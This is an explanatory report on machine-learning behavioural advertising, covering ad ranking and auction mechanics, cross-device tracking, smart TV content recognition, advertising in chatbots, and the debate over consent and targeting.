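# Privacy and AI-driven behavioural advertising: the harms, the dispute over consent, and privacy by design

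## How a machine-learning system picks the advert a person sees

Behavioural advertising selects adverts for people using a record of what they have done, such as the pages they read, the apps they opened, and the goods they bought or left in the basket. Contextual advertising, the older alternative, is based on the page, video or search a person is currently viewing and needs no such record. Advertising pays for much of what people use online without charge. *Regulation of Online Advertising* (von Grafenstein and Herbort, 2024), an expert report for the federation of German consumer organisations, cites estimates that the worldwide digital advertising market was worth $319 billion in 2019 and $550 billion in 2022. The industry defends personalised adverts as more relevant to the people who see them and necessary to fund free services. Critics say the practice exposes private lives, makes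 people vulnerable to manipulation and discrimination, and relies on consent that few people give with any understanding.

Each time a page or feed loads, a machine-learning system estimates how likely the viewer is to click on each advert that could fill the space, or to buy what it offers. This estimate largely determines which advert appears. A fuller record of the viewer usually improves the estimate, and much of the privacy dispute follows from this.

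Three of the terms used here come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. *Personal data* means any information about a person who can be identified, whether by name or by a number such as a device identifier. *Profiling* is automated processing of personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as their interests, health or movements. *Consent* is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made by a statement or a clear action. The advertising trade also distinguishes *first-party data*, which a firm gathers from its own customers and visitors, from *third-party data*, which come from a company that had no direct dealings with the people concerned. A *profile* is the stored record of a person's behaviour and the traits inferred from it.

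### One impression, from page load to report

The *advertiser* pays to show people its message, and the *publisher* owns the page or app with space for adverts. An *ad network* usually connects them, gathering space from many publishers and selling it to many advertisers. There is often also an *ad exchange*, a marketplace where buyers' software bids for each space as it becomes available. A *data broker* compiles records about people it has never dealt with and sells those records to the other parties. Advertisers and publishers once dealt with each other directly. According to von Grafenstein and Herbort, that trade has grown into a network of hundreds of actors that even its members no longer fully understand.

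*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) follows a single campaign through this network. A company that sells meal kits wants to reach busy people who want a convenient meal. It gives the ad network two versions of its advert, one showing a family with children and one without, to find out which sells better. When someone opens a publisher's page, the page sends the ad network a request containing details of the site and an identifier for the visitor. The network runs its targeting model, holds an auction and returns the winning advert while the page is still loading. One showing of an advert to one person is called an *impression*.

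Later the same person signs up for meal kits, probably on a different website. The sign-up is a *conversion*, the action the advertiser is paying for. The ad network then decides which impression to credit, a step called *attribution*. Here it uses the "last touch" rule, which credits the campaign's most recent impression. After doing the same for everyone who saw the campaign, it tells the company how many sign-ups it credited to the advert with children and how many to the one without. If the family advert did better, the company will probably spend more on reaching parents.

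Attribution works only if the network can recognise the viewer and the buyer as the same person, so the industry values identifiers and tries to join a person's phone, laptop and television into one record. Attribution assigns credit by convention and does not measure cause. Under the rules in Google's *About Smart Bidding* for campaigns that aim at conversions, ten seconds of viewing a video advert count as an engagement, and a conversion on the advertiser's website within three days is credited to it. Some of those buyers would have bought anyway. To find out how many, an advertiser can withhold the advert from a comparison group and measure the difference in conversions. The trade publication PPC Land cites one such test, in which automated campaigns at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, produced only 17% of the conversions that Meta's own attribution had reported. A single test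 reported second-hand cannot establish a general rate, but the size of the gap is a concern because the prediction models also train on credited conversions.

### Predicting the click and the purchase

*Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) defines the two quantities that such models estimate. The click-through rate is the probability that a person who is shown an advert clicks on it. The conversion rate is usually the probability that a person who clicks then converts, for example by buying the product. If one viewer in fifty clicks and one in twenty of those who click buys, the chance that showing the advert leads to a click and then a purchase is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Pinterest separately estimates the chance that someone sees the advert and buys without clicking.

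*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the data Meta's model uses to make the estimate. The model takes in demographic details about the viewer, summary figures and a dated list of the viewer's past actions. It also uses information about the advert, including its content, landing page and advertiser. Other inputs are any earlier contact between the viewer and the advertising in question, and the circumstances of the moment, such as the time, the device and the part of the app on the screen. The Meta team set out to exploit the list of past actions, which in its experiments held between 500 and 5,000 entries per person. Each entry had a timestamp, the kind of action, the item concerned and the place in Meta's apps where it happened.

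During training, the model reads the data for a past impression and outputs a probability, which the training program compares with what the person did. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. If the model gives a click a probability of one in ten, the penalty is about 0.1 if the person scrolls past and 2.3 if the person clicks. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and moves on to the next batch of examples. Over enough examples, the penalty is lowest when the forecasts match real frequencies, so that about one in fifty of the impressions given a probability of 0.02 ends in a click. Engineers call such forecasts calibrated. Calibration matters more here than in most uses of machine learning because Meta uses the probabilities to set prices as well as to rank adverts.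 Xiong and colleagues typically trained each version of their model on 30 billion examples from live traffic, and an improvement of 0.02% on their scale of error is enough to measurably affect revenue.

The system has to choose an advert in the moment before it appears, so Meta splits the work. Its retrieval engine, Andromeda (Meta, 2024), first narrows the candidates from tens of millions of adverts to thousands, according to PPC Land. A ranking model then scores the remaining adverts, in a process that has two stages. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), a large model processes thousands of a person's past actions in advance, without considering any particular advert, and stores the result as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person's behaviour. When the person opens the app, a lighter model combines the embedding with their latest actions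 and the available adverts. Xiong and colleagues report that the advance stage uses more than 45 times as much computation as the live stage, counting only the part that reads the history, and credit the two-stage design with 4.3% more conversions on Facebook's feed and short videos.

That embedding is a profile in the ordinary sense, but a person who asked to see it would get a row of unlabelled numbers, with no entry such as "cyclist" or "recently divorced".

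Meta trains its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) on people's responses to adverts and their ordinary activity in its apps, then uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that serve adverts (Meta, 2025). Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that by August 2026 GEM had trillions of parameters in the tables that encode such things as users and items, and billions more elsewhere. Meta trained it on several thousand of the newest graphics processors, using four times as much computation as a year earlier.

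Meta's engineers found that their advertising models follow the same kind of scaling law as large language models, in which each multiplication of computing power brings a predictable gain in accuracy. Meta sees no sign that this is levelling off. Longer histories of people's activity also keep improving the predictions, and a mixture of views, clicks and purchases works better than only the actions that reveal most about intent. These last two findings matter for privacy because they give a company that acts on them a commercial reason to keep more kinds of data for longer, including records of things people only viewed.

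### From a probability to a winner

A probability alone does not pick the advert, since a likely sale of socks may be worth less than an unlikely sale of insurance. The core of the ranking rule is a multiplication:

expected value = predicted probability of the action × what the advertiser will pay for it

In an invented example, a bicycle shop will pay €2 for a conversion and an insurer will pay €5. The model estimates that one viewer, Anna, has a 0.02 probability of responding to the shop's advert and a 0.005 probability of responding to the insurer's. The shop's advert is therefore worth 0.02 × €2 = €0.04, and the insurer's is worth 0.005 × €5 = €0.025. The shop wins despite its lower offer because the model rates its advert as four times as likely to work.

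*Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, by the Uber researcher Badanidiyuru (2026), gives the form of this rule used in automated bidding, where advertisers set a target cost per conversion and leave the bidding to software. For each impression, the software bids the target times the predicted probability of a conversion times an adjustable multiplier. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the best multiplier is exactly 1. A higher multiplier would push the cost per conversion above the target, and a lower one would give up conversions that the advertiser was willing to buy. The shop therefore pays 4 cents to show Anna its advert, which comes to €2 per conversion at one conversion in fifty impressions. In a second-price auction, it would pay the insurer's bid of 2.5 cents, or €1.25 per conversion.

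Another viewer, Ben, who is more interested in insurance than in bicycles, shows why platforms want ever finer data. One model can distinguish him from the first viewer, perhaps because it has their browsing history. A coarser model has only their age and town, so it makes the same average prediction for both.

| What the model can tell | Bicycle shop's bid | Insurer's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
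| Anna, on her own | 0.020 × €2 = 4.0 cents | 0.005 × €5 = 2.5 cents | Shop |
| Ben, on his own | 0.004 × €2 = 0.8 cents | 0.009 × €5 = 4.5 cents | Insurer |
| Anna and Ben, as one group | 0.012 × €2 = 2.4 cents | 0.007 × €5 = 3.5 cents | Insurer, both times |

Under first-price rules, the coarse model brings in 7 cents from the pair and the fine one 8.5. Badanidiyuru proves more generally that a finer model never lowers the platform's revenue when advertisers have a cost target and no budget limit. The proof assumes perfectly calibrated predictions, which no real system has. In other settings the guarantee mostly fails. If both advertisers bid their expected value under second-price rules, the fine model yields 3.3 cents and the coarse one 4.8, because only the insurer bids much for Ben and only the shop bids much for Anna. Platforms therefore have a sound financial reason to collect detailed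 data for some auctions, but in others the extra detail may not raise their revenue.

Platforms also add their own terms to the product of probability and price. Google's *Ad Rank* lists the bid, the quality of the advert and its landing page, the searcher's location and device, and the nature of the search terms. It notes that an advertiser can win a higher position than its rivals at a lower price. In an example from Google's *The ad auction*, a man searches for "pizza delivery". The system collects the adverts with matching keywords, then removes those that target another country, break the rules or fall below a minimum score before the rest compete. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* says that Meta's auction also combines the bid, the estimated chance of a response and the advert's quality into one total.

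### Lookalike audiences and the feedback loop

Advertisers also supply their own data. A *custom audience* is a list of people the advertiser already knows, which the platform matches to its accounts. In *About audience signals for Performance Max campaigns*, Google invites businesses to supply lists of customers, such as email subscribers, and of people who have visited their website, used their app or watched their videos.

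A *lookalike audience* extends such a list to other users who resemble the customers on it. The platform trains a model to distinguish these customers from everybody else using the data it holds on both, scores its remaining users for resemblance, and offers the advertiser those with the highest scores. The advertiser does not normally learn who they are. A person may be included without ever having heard of the firm or given it any data, because the platform uses the customers' data and its own record of that person. This is a problem for any scheme in which individuals decide about their own data, since customers who agree to the use of their data also help the platform sort people who have not agreed.

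Each impression then becomes training data for later predictions, recorded as a success if Anna clicks and as a failure if she scrolls past. Meta continuously trains its largest advertising models on new data. Advertisers also learn from the responses. Once the meal-kit company in Hogan and colleagues' example knows that parents respond, it can test whether busy new parents prefer healthy meals, then move on to narrower questions. Automated bidders adjust too, so a change in the predictions changes the bids, which changes the adverts that people see and respond to.

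A model learns only from responses to adverts that it helped to select, so an early bias in who sees which advert can produce data that seem to confirm it. The model is also optimised for the goal it was given, which may differ from what the advertiser meant. PPC Land reports a persistent complaint among practitioners that a system set to get clicks increasingly shows adverts to older people, who click more, regardless of the audience the advertiser wanted to reach.

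### What advertisers no longer choose

Under the older method, a person chose the audiences. Meta's developer documentation still describes this approach, in which the advertiser creates a separate set of adverts for each audience, with its own bid, and can then see what each audience costs. A shop's marketer might define one group as women aged 25 to 40 in Lyon who are interested in cycling, and another as recent visitors to the shop's website. Facebook's 2019 paper *Understanding Liquidity* was already urging advertisers to take their "hands off the controls" and let the money be spent on whichever impression the system rated most valuable.

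Meta's automated advertising products, called Advantage+, can choose much of an advert's audience. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* (June 2026 version) lists the limits an advertiser can still fix: location, minimum age, language, and the exclusion of people on a given list. The minimum age must be between 18 and 25, and the maximum stays at 65. An advertiser can enter an age range of 25 to 35, but according to PPC Land, the system now treats such entries as suggestions. Custom and lookalike audiences are also now starting points, and the system may show the advert to people outside them. The feature is on by default for a new set of adverts, but advertisers can switch it off.

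Meta has removed other controls. According to PPC Land's chronology, it removed the option to exclude people by detailed interest in January 2025. In August 2026 some advertisers reported that they could no longer choose where in Meta's apps their adverts appear. The replacement lets them cut their bid for an unwanted place by at most 90%. Advertisers have long been able to leave bidding to Meta. Jon Loomer (2025), who teaches Meta advertising, says Meta bids whatever it takes to win suitable auctions unless the advertiser sets limits.

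Google's equivalent is Performance Max. The advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, the conversions to count, and some text and images. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the company's software then finds the likely customers, picks the advert and sets the bid across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Google's other services. It can also write headlines and generate videos. Audience lists are optional hints, and Google may go beyond them to anyone it considers likely to convert. The bid takes into account details that few marketers could weigh by hand, including the searcher's city and browser, the time of day, the exact words of the query and, for display adverts, how many pages of the advertiser's site a person viewed and the price of the goods. In Google's example, a furniture shop's bid may change because someone looked at expensive sofas and not at cheaper lamps.

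Manual choice lasted longest in search advertising, where advertisers picked the keywords. Google's AI Max for Search campaigns, which left its test phase in April 2026, can match adverts to searches without keywords. Google says advertisers who turn it on typically get 14% more conversions, or conversion value, at a similar cost. That figure comes from Google's internal data and excludes retailers.

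Meta's automated campaigns were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, up from roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024, according to PPC Land. That is about a third of Meta's advertising revenue at that quarter's rate. PPC Land traces the shift to April 2021, when Apple restricted the identifiers that let Meta follow people from an advert to a purchase, and Meta began modelling what it could no longer observe. Apple's change can only be part of the explanation, because Facebook was already arguing for automation two years earlier. But if PPC Land is even partly right, a privacy measure helped to shift targeting decisions from advertisers to Meta's models.

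If an advertiser selects people "interested in diabetes", a regulator can identify that choice and forbid it. But a model trained on thousands of actions can send the same advert to much the same people without anyone at the advertiser or the platform having chosen diabetes, so there is no such choice to forbid.

### Open auctions and closed platforms

In the process described so far, the platform both holds the data and runs the auction. Much of the advertising on news sites and in independent apps is instead sold through *real-time bidding*. When a page loads, the publisher's software sends an ad exchange a bid request, which typically contains the page's address, the type of device, an approximate location and an identifier for the viewer. The exchange passes the request to many bidding firms that act for advertisers. Each firm looks up the identifier in its own records, or in data bought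 from a broker, predicts what the impression is worth to its clients, and bids within a fraction of a second. The highest bid usually wins, and the winning advert appears on the page.

Only one bidder wins, but every firm that received the request has seen the data in it. Contracts can forbid the losing firms to keep the data, but the exchange has no practical way to monitor what happens on their servers. Consent has to cover every firm that receives the request. Von Grafenstein and Herbort describe the industry's attempt to organise this consent, the Transparency and Consent Framework of the trade body IAB Europe, as an effort by thousands of companies to agree on common rules for asking permission and sharing data.

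On a single platform, the advertiser supplies instructions and money and gets counts back. The profile stays with the platform, and advertisers who lose the auction learn nothing about the viewer. This is a clear improvement over real-time bidding in how many strangers handle a person's data. However, the platform holds a far fuller record than most bidders could assemble, and it collects data from many sources. Google requires advertisers to turn on conversion tracking to use automated bidding, which means they report back what people do after they click. A shop that never sells a customer list may still be telling Google or Meta about each purchase its customers make.

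## How data from phones, televisions, homes and chatbots are joined into one profile

When a bicycle shop reports a sale to Meta, it adds an entry to a record that may already cover the buyer's reading, movements and television viewing. Most of these entries arrive without a name. Advertising companies identify a browser by one number, a phone by another and a television by a third. A model can use the three records together only after someone has matched them to the same person.

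### Websites, apps and shops

On the web, collection mostly relies on cookies and pixels. A *cookie* is a small piece of text that a server stores in a browser and later reads to recognise that browser. If many shops and newspapers load something from the same advertising company on their sites, the company can read its own cookie on each site and list the pages the browser has opened. Often the sites load a *tracking pixel*, an invisible one-pixel image. The browser's request for the image identifies the open page to the company's server. The advertising industry also uses "pixel" for small programs, such as Meta's, that report searches, baskets and purchases.

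Opting out reduces this traffic but does not end it. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) tested how websites respond to opt-outs under California's privacy law, which lets people refuse the sale and sharing of their data. After an opt-out, 5–7% of publishers stopped loading tracking pixels and 57–64% loaded fewer, but 29–38% loaded as many as before or more. A pixel that still loads does not prove a breach, because a publisher can also comply by passing the refusal on to the companies that receive the data, though the visitor cannot check whether those companies respect it.

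Phone apps pass on data through a *software development kit* rather than shared cookies. The kit is ready-made code from an advertising or analytics company, which developers build into the app and which runs with the app's permissions. If a weather app can read the phone's location, so can the advertising code inside it. That code can send the coordinates along with the phone's advertising identifier, a number the operating system provides for advertising, which the owner can reset or withhold. A few weeks of coordinates usually reveal where someone sleeps and works.

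Browsers and ad blockers can stop many cookies and pixels, but not a *server-to-server upload*, in which the shop's computers send a record of the sale straight to the platform. The shop attaches what it knows about the buyer, typically an email address or phone number, and the platform looks for the matching account. Loyalty cards let shops upload in-store purchases in the same way, because the card links each purchase to the contact details the customer gave when joining. A supermarket can therefore upload a purchase of nappies even if the customer paid in cash.

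### Exact matching, and why a hashed email is not anonymous

Companies have two methods of *cross-device tracking*, the linking of a person's devices to combine their data into one profile. One method is exact and needs an identifier shared by the devices, such as a login. If Anna signs in to the same video service on her phone and her television, the service can link both devices to her.

Companies that do not share a login can match people by email address or phone number, which they usually hash first. A *hash* is the output of a formula that turns any text into a string of characters of fixed length, and nobody can run the formula backwards. The same address always gives the same string, so if the shop hashes Anna's email address and the platform hashes the addresses of all its users, the matching string identifies her account. A company can also recover the original text by hashing guesses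 until one matches. Only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers are possible, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Companies sometimes describe hashed addresses as anonymous, but staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned companies in July 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous.

Advertising in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, already uses this kind of matching. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) describes a test in which the news site 404 Media ran its own adverts in the chatbot. Advertisers could upload email addresses and phone numbers, hashed or not, or the advertising identifiers of Android phones, and OpenAI then looked for the matching users. OpenAI told 404 Media that an advertiser can aim adverts at a list only if at least 25,000 users match, that advertisers cannot see who matched, and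 that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours. These limits make it hard to single out one person, but OpenAI still learns which of its users are the advertiser's customers.

### Probabilistic matching

When two devices share no login or address, a company can estimate whether they have the same owner from the networks they use, when they are active and where they are taken. The calculation starts with the odds of a shared owner before any evidence. For each clue, it multiplies those odds by how many times more common the clue is among pairs of devices with the same owner than among pairs with different owners.

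In an invented example, a company wants to know whether a phone and a television share an owner. Its records cover about a million phones, so the starting odds are 1 to 1,000,000. The two devices use the same home internet connection, which the company estimates multiplies the odds by 100,000. They are also active on the same evenings and silent during the same holidays, which it estimates multiplies the odds by another 50.

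| Evidence so far | Factor | Odds that they share an owner | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Same home connection | 100,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Same evenings and holidays | 50 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

The last probability is 5 ÷ (5 + 1). Companies can learn such factors from pairs of devices that a login has already confirmed.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the second clue adds independent information. In a shared home it often does not, because Anna's husband uses the same connection and goes on the same holidays. If allowing for this cuts the second factor from 50 to 5, the final odds are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The evidence then identifies the household with some confidence, but not the person in it. Advertisers can tolerate this because a wrong match wastes a few impressions, but for Anna it can mean that adverts prompted by her private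 searches appear on her husband's phone or the living-room television.

### How two companies linked browsing to app accounts

Until June 2025, Meta and the Russian technology company Yandex could link what people read online on Android phones to their social media accounts, even when they browsed without logging in, which many assume keeps the two separate. *Bridges to Self*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes how this worked.

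In Meta's case, the Facebook or Instagram app ran in the background, where it could receive messages from other software on the same phone. When the phone's owner visited a website that used Meta's pixel, the pixel's code sent its cookie number to the app, which reported it to Meta along with the logged-in account. From then on, Meta could link visits recorded under a seemingly anonymous cookie to a named person. The match was exact, and the person did not have to type an email address anywhere.

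The technique got around most of the precautions an informed user might take. It worked in the browser's private mode and after the user had cleared cookies, two measures that users had long heard would protect them (Android Authority, 2025). Resetting the advertising identifier, using a virtual private network (which hides a phone's internet address) and separating work and personal profiles on Android did not stop it either. On some sites, the pixels began sending data before the visitor had accepted the cookie banner.

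The researchers crawled the web and analysed the apps, and found Meta's and Yandex's scripts on millions of websites. Both companies ended the practice on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings, and browser makers have since added defences. The researchers established that the link existed, but they could not see what Meta or Yandex did with the linked data on their own servers.

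### What televisions report

Most new televisions connect to the internet, and many have *automatic content recognition*, which identifies what is on the screen. The television captures frames or sound at short intervals and reduces them to a compact fingerprint. It sends the fingerprint to a server, which compares it with a library of programmes, films and adverts. The manufacturer can then group viewers for advertisers, whichever channel they watch.

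In *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024) measured this traffic in detail for the first time. They ran a Samsung and an LG television in Britain and the United States and recorded everything the sets sent and received. Each test lasted an hour and covered one of six situations, including broadcast television, the Netflix or YouTube app, and a laptop or games console connected by HDMI. The team repeated the tests with the user logged in and out, and with tracking allowed and refused. Because the sets encrypted their traffic, the team could see its volume and destination but not its contents.

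In Britain, the LG set exchanged about 4.8 megabytes with its recognition server during an hour of broadcast television and 4.3 megabytes during an hour of HDMI input. With the Netflix or YouTube app it exchanged about 0.26 megabytes, the same as when idle. Anselmi and colleagues suggest that copyright or the app owners' wishes prevent manufacturers from tracking viewing in those apps. The television therefore seems to recognise a video played on a laptop connected by HDMI, but not the same video played in its own YouTube app. People who use a television only as a monitor are unlikely to expect it to send data about what their computer displays.

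In the American tests, recognition also covered the manufacturers' own streaming channels. Logging out made no difference in either country, so the team suspected that the system identifies the television by its advertising identifier or internet address instead of by an account. Refusing all tracking stopped the traffic completely on both brands.

That last result no longer holds for every set. *Watching the Watchers* (Mammadov, Joshi and colleagues, 2027), due to appear at a privacy conference next year, tested 12 televisions from ten manufacturers. According to the Northeastern University researchers' summary of the paper, the operating systems on these sets run about 95% of smart televisions in the United States. The team ran 5,943 automated experiments, testing the sets with recognition switched on and again after opting out.

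The technology site The Verge reported the results in November 2026, and the anoni.net community's *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026) summarises them. Most sets stopped contacting the suspected recognition servers after an opt-out. Samsung's traffic fell but did not stop, and Vizio's did not change. On two sets running Roku's software, recognition continued on Roku's own channel. Samsung says it stops collecting at once and deletes the earlier data. Vizio says the remaining traffic is routine diagnostics. Because the traffic is encrypted, the study cannot disprove either statement. The contrast with Samsung's clean result in 2024 may come from a different model or newer software. Owners who opt out have less evidence than the researchers, because they can rely only on what the manufacturer tells them.

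The Northeastern team also found a security flaw in Vidaa, the operating system on televisions from Hisense, Toshiba and others. The flaw let them receive other people's recognition results, and in three hours they collected data from more than a million sets. Vidaa has since added a login requirement. Each message the team received included an identifier that the owner cannot reset, so every later record from that television will carry the same number and can be linked to earlier ones.

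### The television cases, from Vizio to Texas

The FTC and the state of New Jersey brought the first major case, against Vizio, in 2017. They accused the company of recording second-by-second viewing on 11 million televisions without consent. Vizio also supplied the sets' internet addresses to data companies, which used them to match televisions to households and add each household's age, income, marital status and education to the viewing records. Vizio paid $2.2 million and agreed to ask for express consent before collecting such data.

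The order bound only Vizio, and the rest of the industry kept using the technology. In December 2025, Texas sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL. Samsung settled in February 2026 and must now obtain express consent from Texans before it collects or processes their viewing data. LG settled in May and agreed to show a pop-up notice on its televisions, seek informed consent and offer a simple way to refuse. The other three cases were still pending in mid-May, according to anoni.net. Because both companies settled, no court has decided whether their earlier practice was lawful. The published terms protect only people in Texas.

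Other complaints have followed. Nebraska sued TCL in November 2026, alleging that it recorded everything people watched and sold the information to data brokers and advertisers without giving them a meaningful chance to opt out, according to KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026). TCL told The Verge that the recognition feature comes from the operating system's provider or other outside software, and that users choose at setup whether to turn it on. *Amazon Fire TV Privacy Class Action Lawsuit (2026)* (Levine, 2026) describes similar, as yet unproven allegations against Amazon. In Portugal, a consumer association has asked the courts to examine LG's televisions, according to TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work*. LG denies the press report behind the case, which said it had created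 "216,000 spy TVs".

The default setting appears to be changing. In 2024, Anselmi and colleagues described tracking as the default option at setup. In November 2026, Samsung, LG and Amazon told The Verge that recognition is off unless the user turns it on, and Roku said the same for the United States. If their statements are accurate, users no longer have to search through the menus to refuse, although a setup screen can still steer them towards agreeing.

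### Smart speakers and cars

Some requests to a smart speaker reveal a person's interests directly, such as a question about pregnancy or a request for a child's song. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, tested whether such requests affect advertising elsewhere. They created artificial users, each of whom spoke to an Amazon Echo about one subject, such as fashion or health, using the third-party voice apps that Amazon calls skills. A control user expressed no particular interest. The team then opened websites as each user and recorded how much advertisers bid in real-time auctions to reach that user.

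Some advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for users with a known interest as for the control, though the typical difference was smaller. Because the researchers controlled what each user did, the results are good evidence that speaker use affected the price of adverts on unrelated websites. They do not show that advertisers received recordings, since Amazon can infer an interest and sell advertisers access to people who have it. Amazon said at the time that it does not share Alexa requests with advertising networks, but that a purchase or a song played through Alexa may inform the adverts people see. The study's results are fairly consistent with that account.

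Cars record location and driving behaviour, and when someone connects a phone, they sometimes record its contacts and messages too. In January 2025, the FTC accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations, in some cases every three seconds, and selling the data without proper consent. The buyers included firms that supply insurers, so the case is stronger evidence that car data is sold than that it is used in advertising. But the place where a car is parked overnight would link it to a household as easily as an internet address links a television to one.

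### Conversations as advertising data

A search for "cheap flats Lyon" suggests that someone is moving. The same person may tell a chatbot that their marriage is over, that they have two children and that they are short of money. Advertising systems used to infer such facts from indirect signs, but people now type them into chatbots.

Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use typed and spoken conversations with its AI assistant to choose posts and adverts. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups and adverts for boots. Meta said it would not base adverts on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It offered no separate opt-out, and the change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

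Excluding sensitive subjects is a real limit, but it depends on software sorting conversations correctly. For example, a request for a step-free hotel near a cancer hospital is a travel question that also reveals an illness. If the system files it under travel, the exclusion does not apply and the illness can still influence the adverts.

OpenAI shows adverts to people on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts the company's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that a language model reads several turns of the conversation to work out what the user wants, and that the system then holds an auction. According to Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026), OpenAI's software writes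 its own search query from the chat and matches adverts to that query. Advertisers cannot see these queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report on individual prompts. This keeps conversations away from advertisers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a query contains a guess about someone's health or finances.

At least in Europe, the data OpenAI uses for adverts depends on the user's choice. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) analyses the company's European privacy policy of August 2026. With the user's consent, OpenAI may personalise adverts using account details, the user's content, usage and device data, and earlier chats. Without consent, it can show generic adverts based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. For generic adverts it relies on "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that allows a company to process data without consent unless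 the person's rights outweigh the company's interests. The policy also mentions a free version without adverts but with extra restrictions. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes adverts that do not use past chats or stored memories, which matches only the generic kind.

An advert chosen using the current chat is contextual, while one chosen using past chats is behavioural. This distinction is weaker for chatbots than for news pages, because an hour-long conversation can reveal as much about a person as months of browsing. A system that processes all of it has something close to a profile of that person, even if it keeps none of the conversation afterwards.

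OpenAI has also begun to collect data outside the chatbot. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced this collection on the researcher's own phone. ChatGPT creates a random identifier, links it to the user's account and stores it in a cookie. Companies that advertise in ChatGPT put OpenAI's pixel on their own websites. When the user visits one of these sites, the pixel sends OpenAI the identifier and details of the page. Buchodi found 936 such pixels on 1,029 web addresses. One person's test cannot establish how OpenAI uses these records, which advertisers also need to link sales to their ads. But Meta and Google have long used the same method, and it allows OpenAI to connect a conversation about back pain with a later visit to a mattress shop's website.

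Personal agents read a user's email, compare products and make purchases on request. A company that runs both an agent and an advertising business would not need to infer which records belong to the same person, because a single login would show it what the user wanted, which alternatives they rejected and what they bought. The effect on privacy would depend largely on whether the company kept the data it needs to carry out the user's requests separate from the data it uses to sell adverts.

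### Who receives the notice in a shared home

Consent under the GDPR must be informed, so a company has to reach the person whose data it collects. A website can show visitors a banner, although banners work poorly. A smart speaker has no screen to display one. Its owner accepts the terms once, in a phone app, and everyone else in the room talks to it without being told anything about the data collection.

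Televisions can display a privacy notice, but it competes with the programme for attention, and the controls are hard to find. Anselmi and colleagues had to change eleven settings on the LG set and six on the Samsung to refuse all tracking and advertising options. The names of the options were of limited help. LG listed "Viewing information" separately from "Interest-based & Cross-device advertising", and one option was called "Who.Where.What?". The team also had to accept the general terms and privacy policy in every test, because the sets would otherwise block most of their content.

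A shared device adds a legal difficulty because one adult cannot normally consent for another. Anna may have agreed to content recognition when she set up the television, but her husband, their lodger and a visiting friend have not. The television also records what they watch, and matching software may then attribute it to Anna. In many homes, children watch too. Florida accused Roku of illegally collecting and selling children's data, and Roku agreed to spend an estimated $25 million on parental controls and privacy protections for children, according to Law360's *Fla., Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Suit*.

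The pop-up in LG's Texas settlement is better than a notice buried in a menu, but whoever is holding the remote control decides for everyone who watches.

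## The cases for keeping targeted advertising and for banning it

The advertising industry and its critics disagree about whether clearer notices could be enough. Industry groups want people to have a choice and regulators to enforce existing laws. Consumer and digital rights groups want to end targeted advertising, because they expect companies to get around any choice people are given as long as profiles earn money.

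### Free services in return for data

The trade body IAB Europe describes targeted advertising as a "value exchange" that funds free content and services. People give their attention and data instead of money. Serving one more reader costs a website almost nothing, yet a subscription excludes anyone who doesn't pay. Advertising lets people use the same service regardless of income. Targeting makes each impression worth more to the advertiser, and the industry warns that without the extra revenue, services would introduce paywalls or get worse.

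For IAB Europe's *Optimisation Over Reform*, the research firm Kantar Media surveyed consumers in 12 EU countries. Nearly nine in ten users of personal email, search engines and online news got them free, and more than half of those surveyed thought losing ad-funded access would damage society. These findings are good evidence that people value the services but weaker evidence for targeting, since a service can carry adverts without tracking anyone.

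Small firms are central to the industry's case. A supermarket chain can afford to advertise to everybody, but a maker of left-handed guitars needs to reach the few people who might want one. Clifford Chance's *The future of ads regulation in the EU* (2025), a law firm's article that largely shares the industry's view, argues that digital advertising lets small companies compete with established brands without the cost of traditional marketing. SME Europe, a small-business group, says small firms depend on lawful, consent-based tools to stay competitive.

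In a submission to the European Commission, Meta (2026) linked its personalised advertising tools to €213 billion of economic activity and 1.44 million jobs in the EU in 2024. This link does not establish that the tools caused the activity, and some of the sales would have happened with other adverts or none. Meta also cites a working paper in which the economists Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman found that American venture capital investment in Europe fell by more than 20% after the GDPR took effect. Their result concerns data protection law as a whole, so it is better evidence for a general warning about the economic cost of privacy rules than for a prediction about a ban on targeting.

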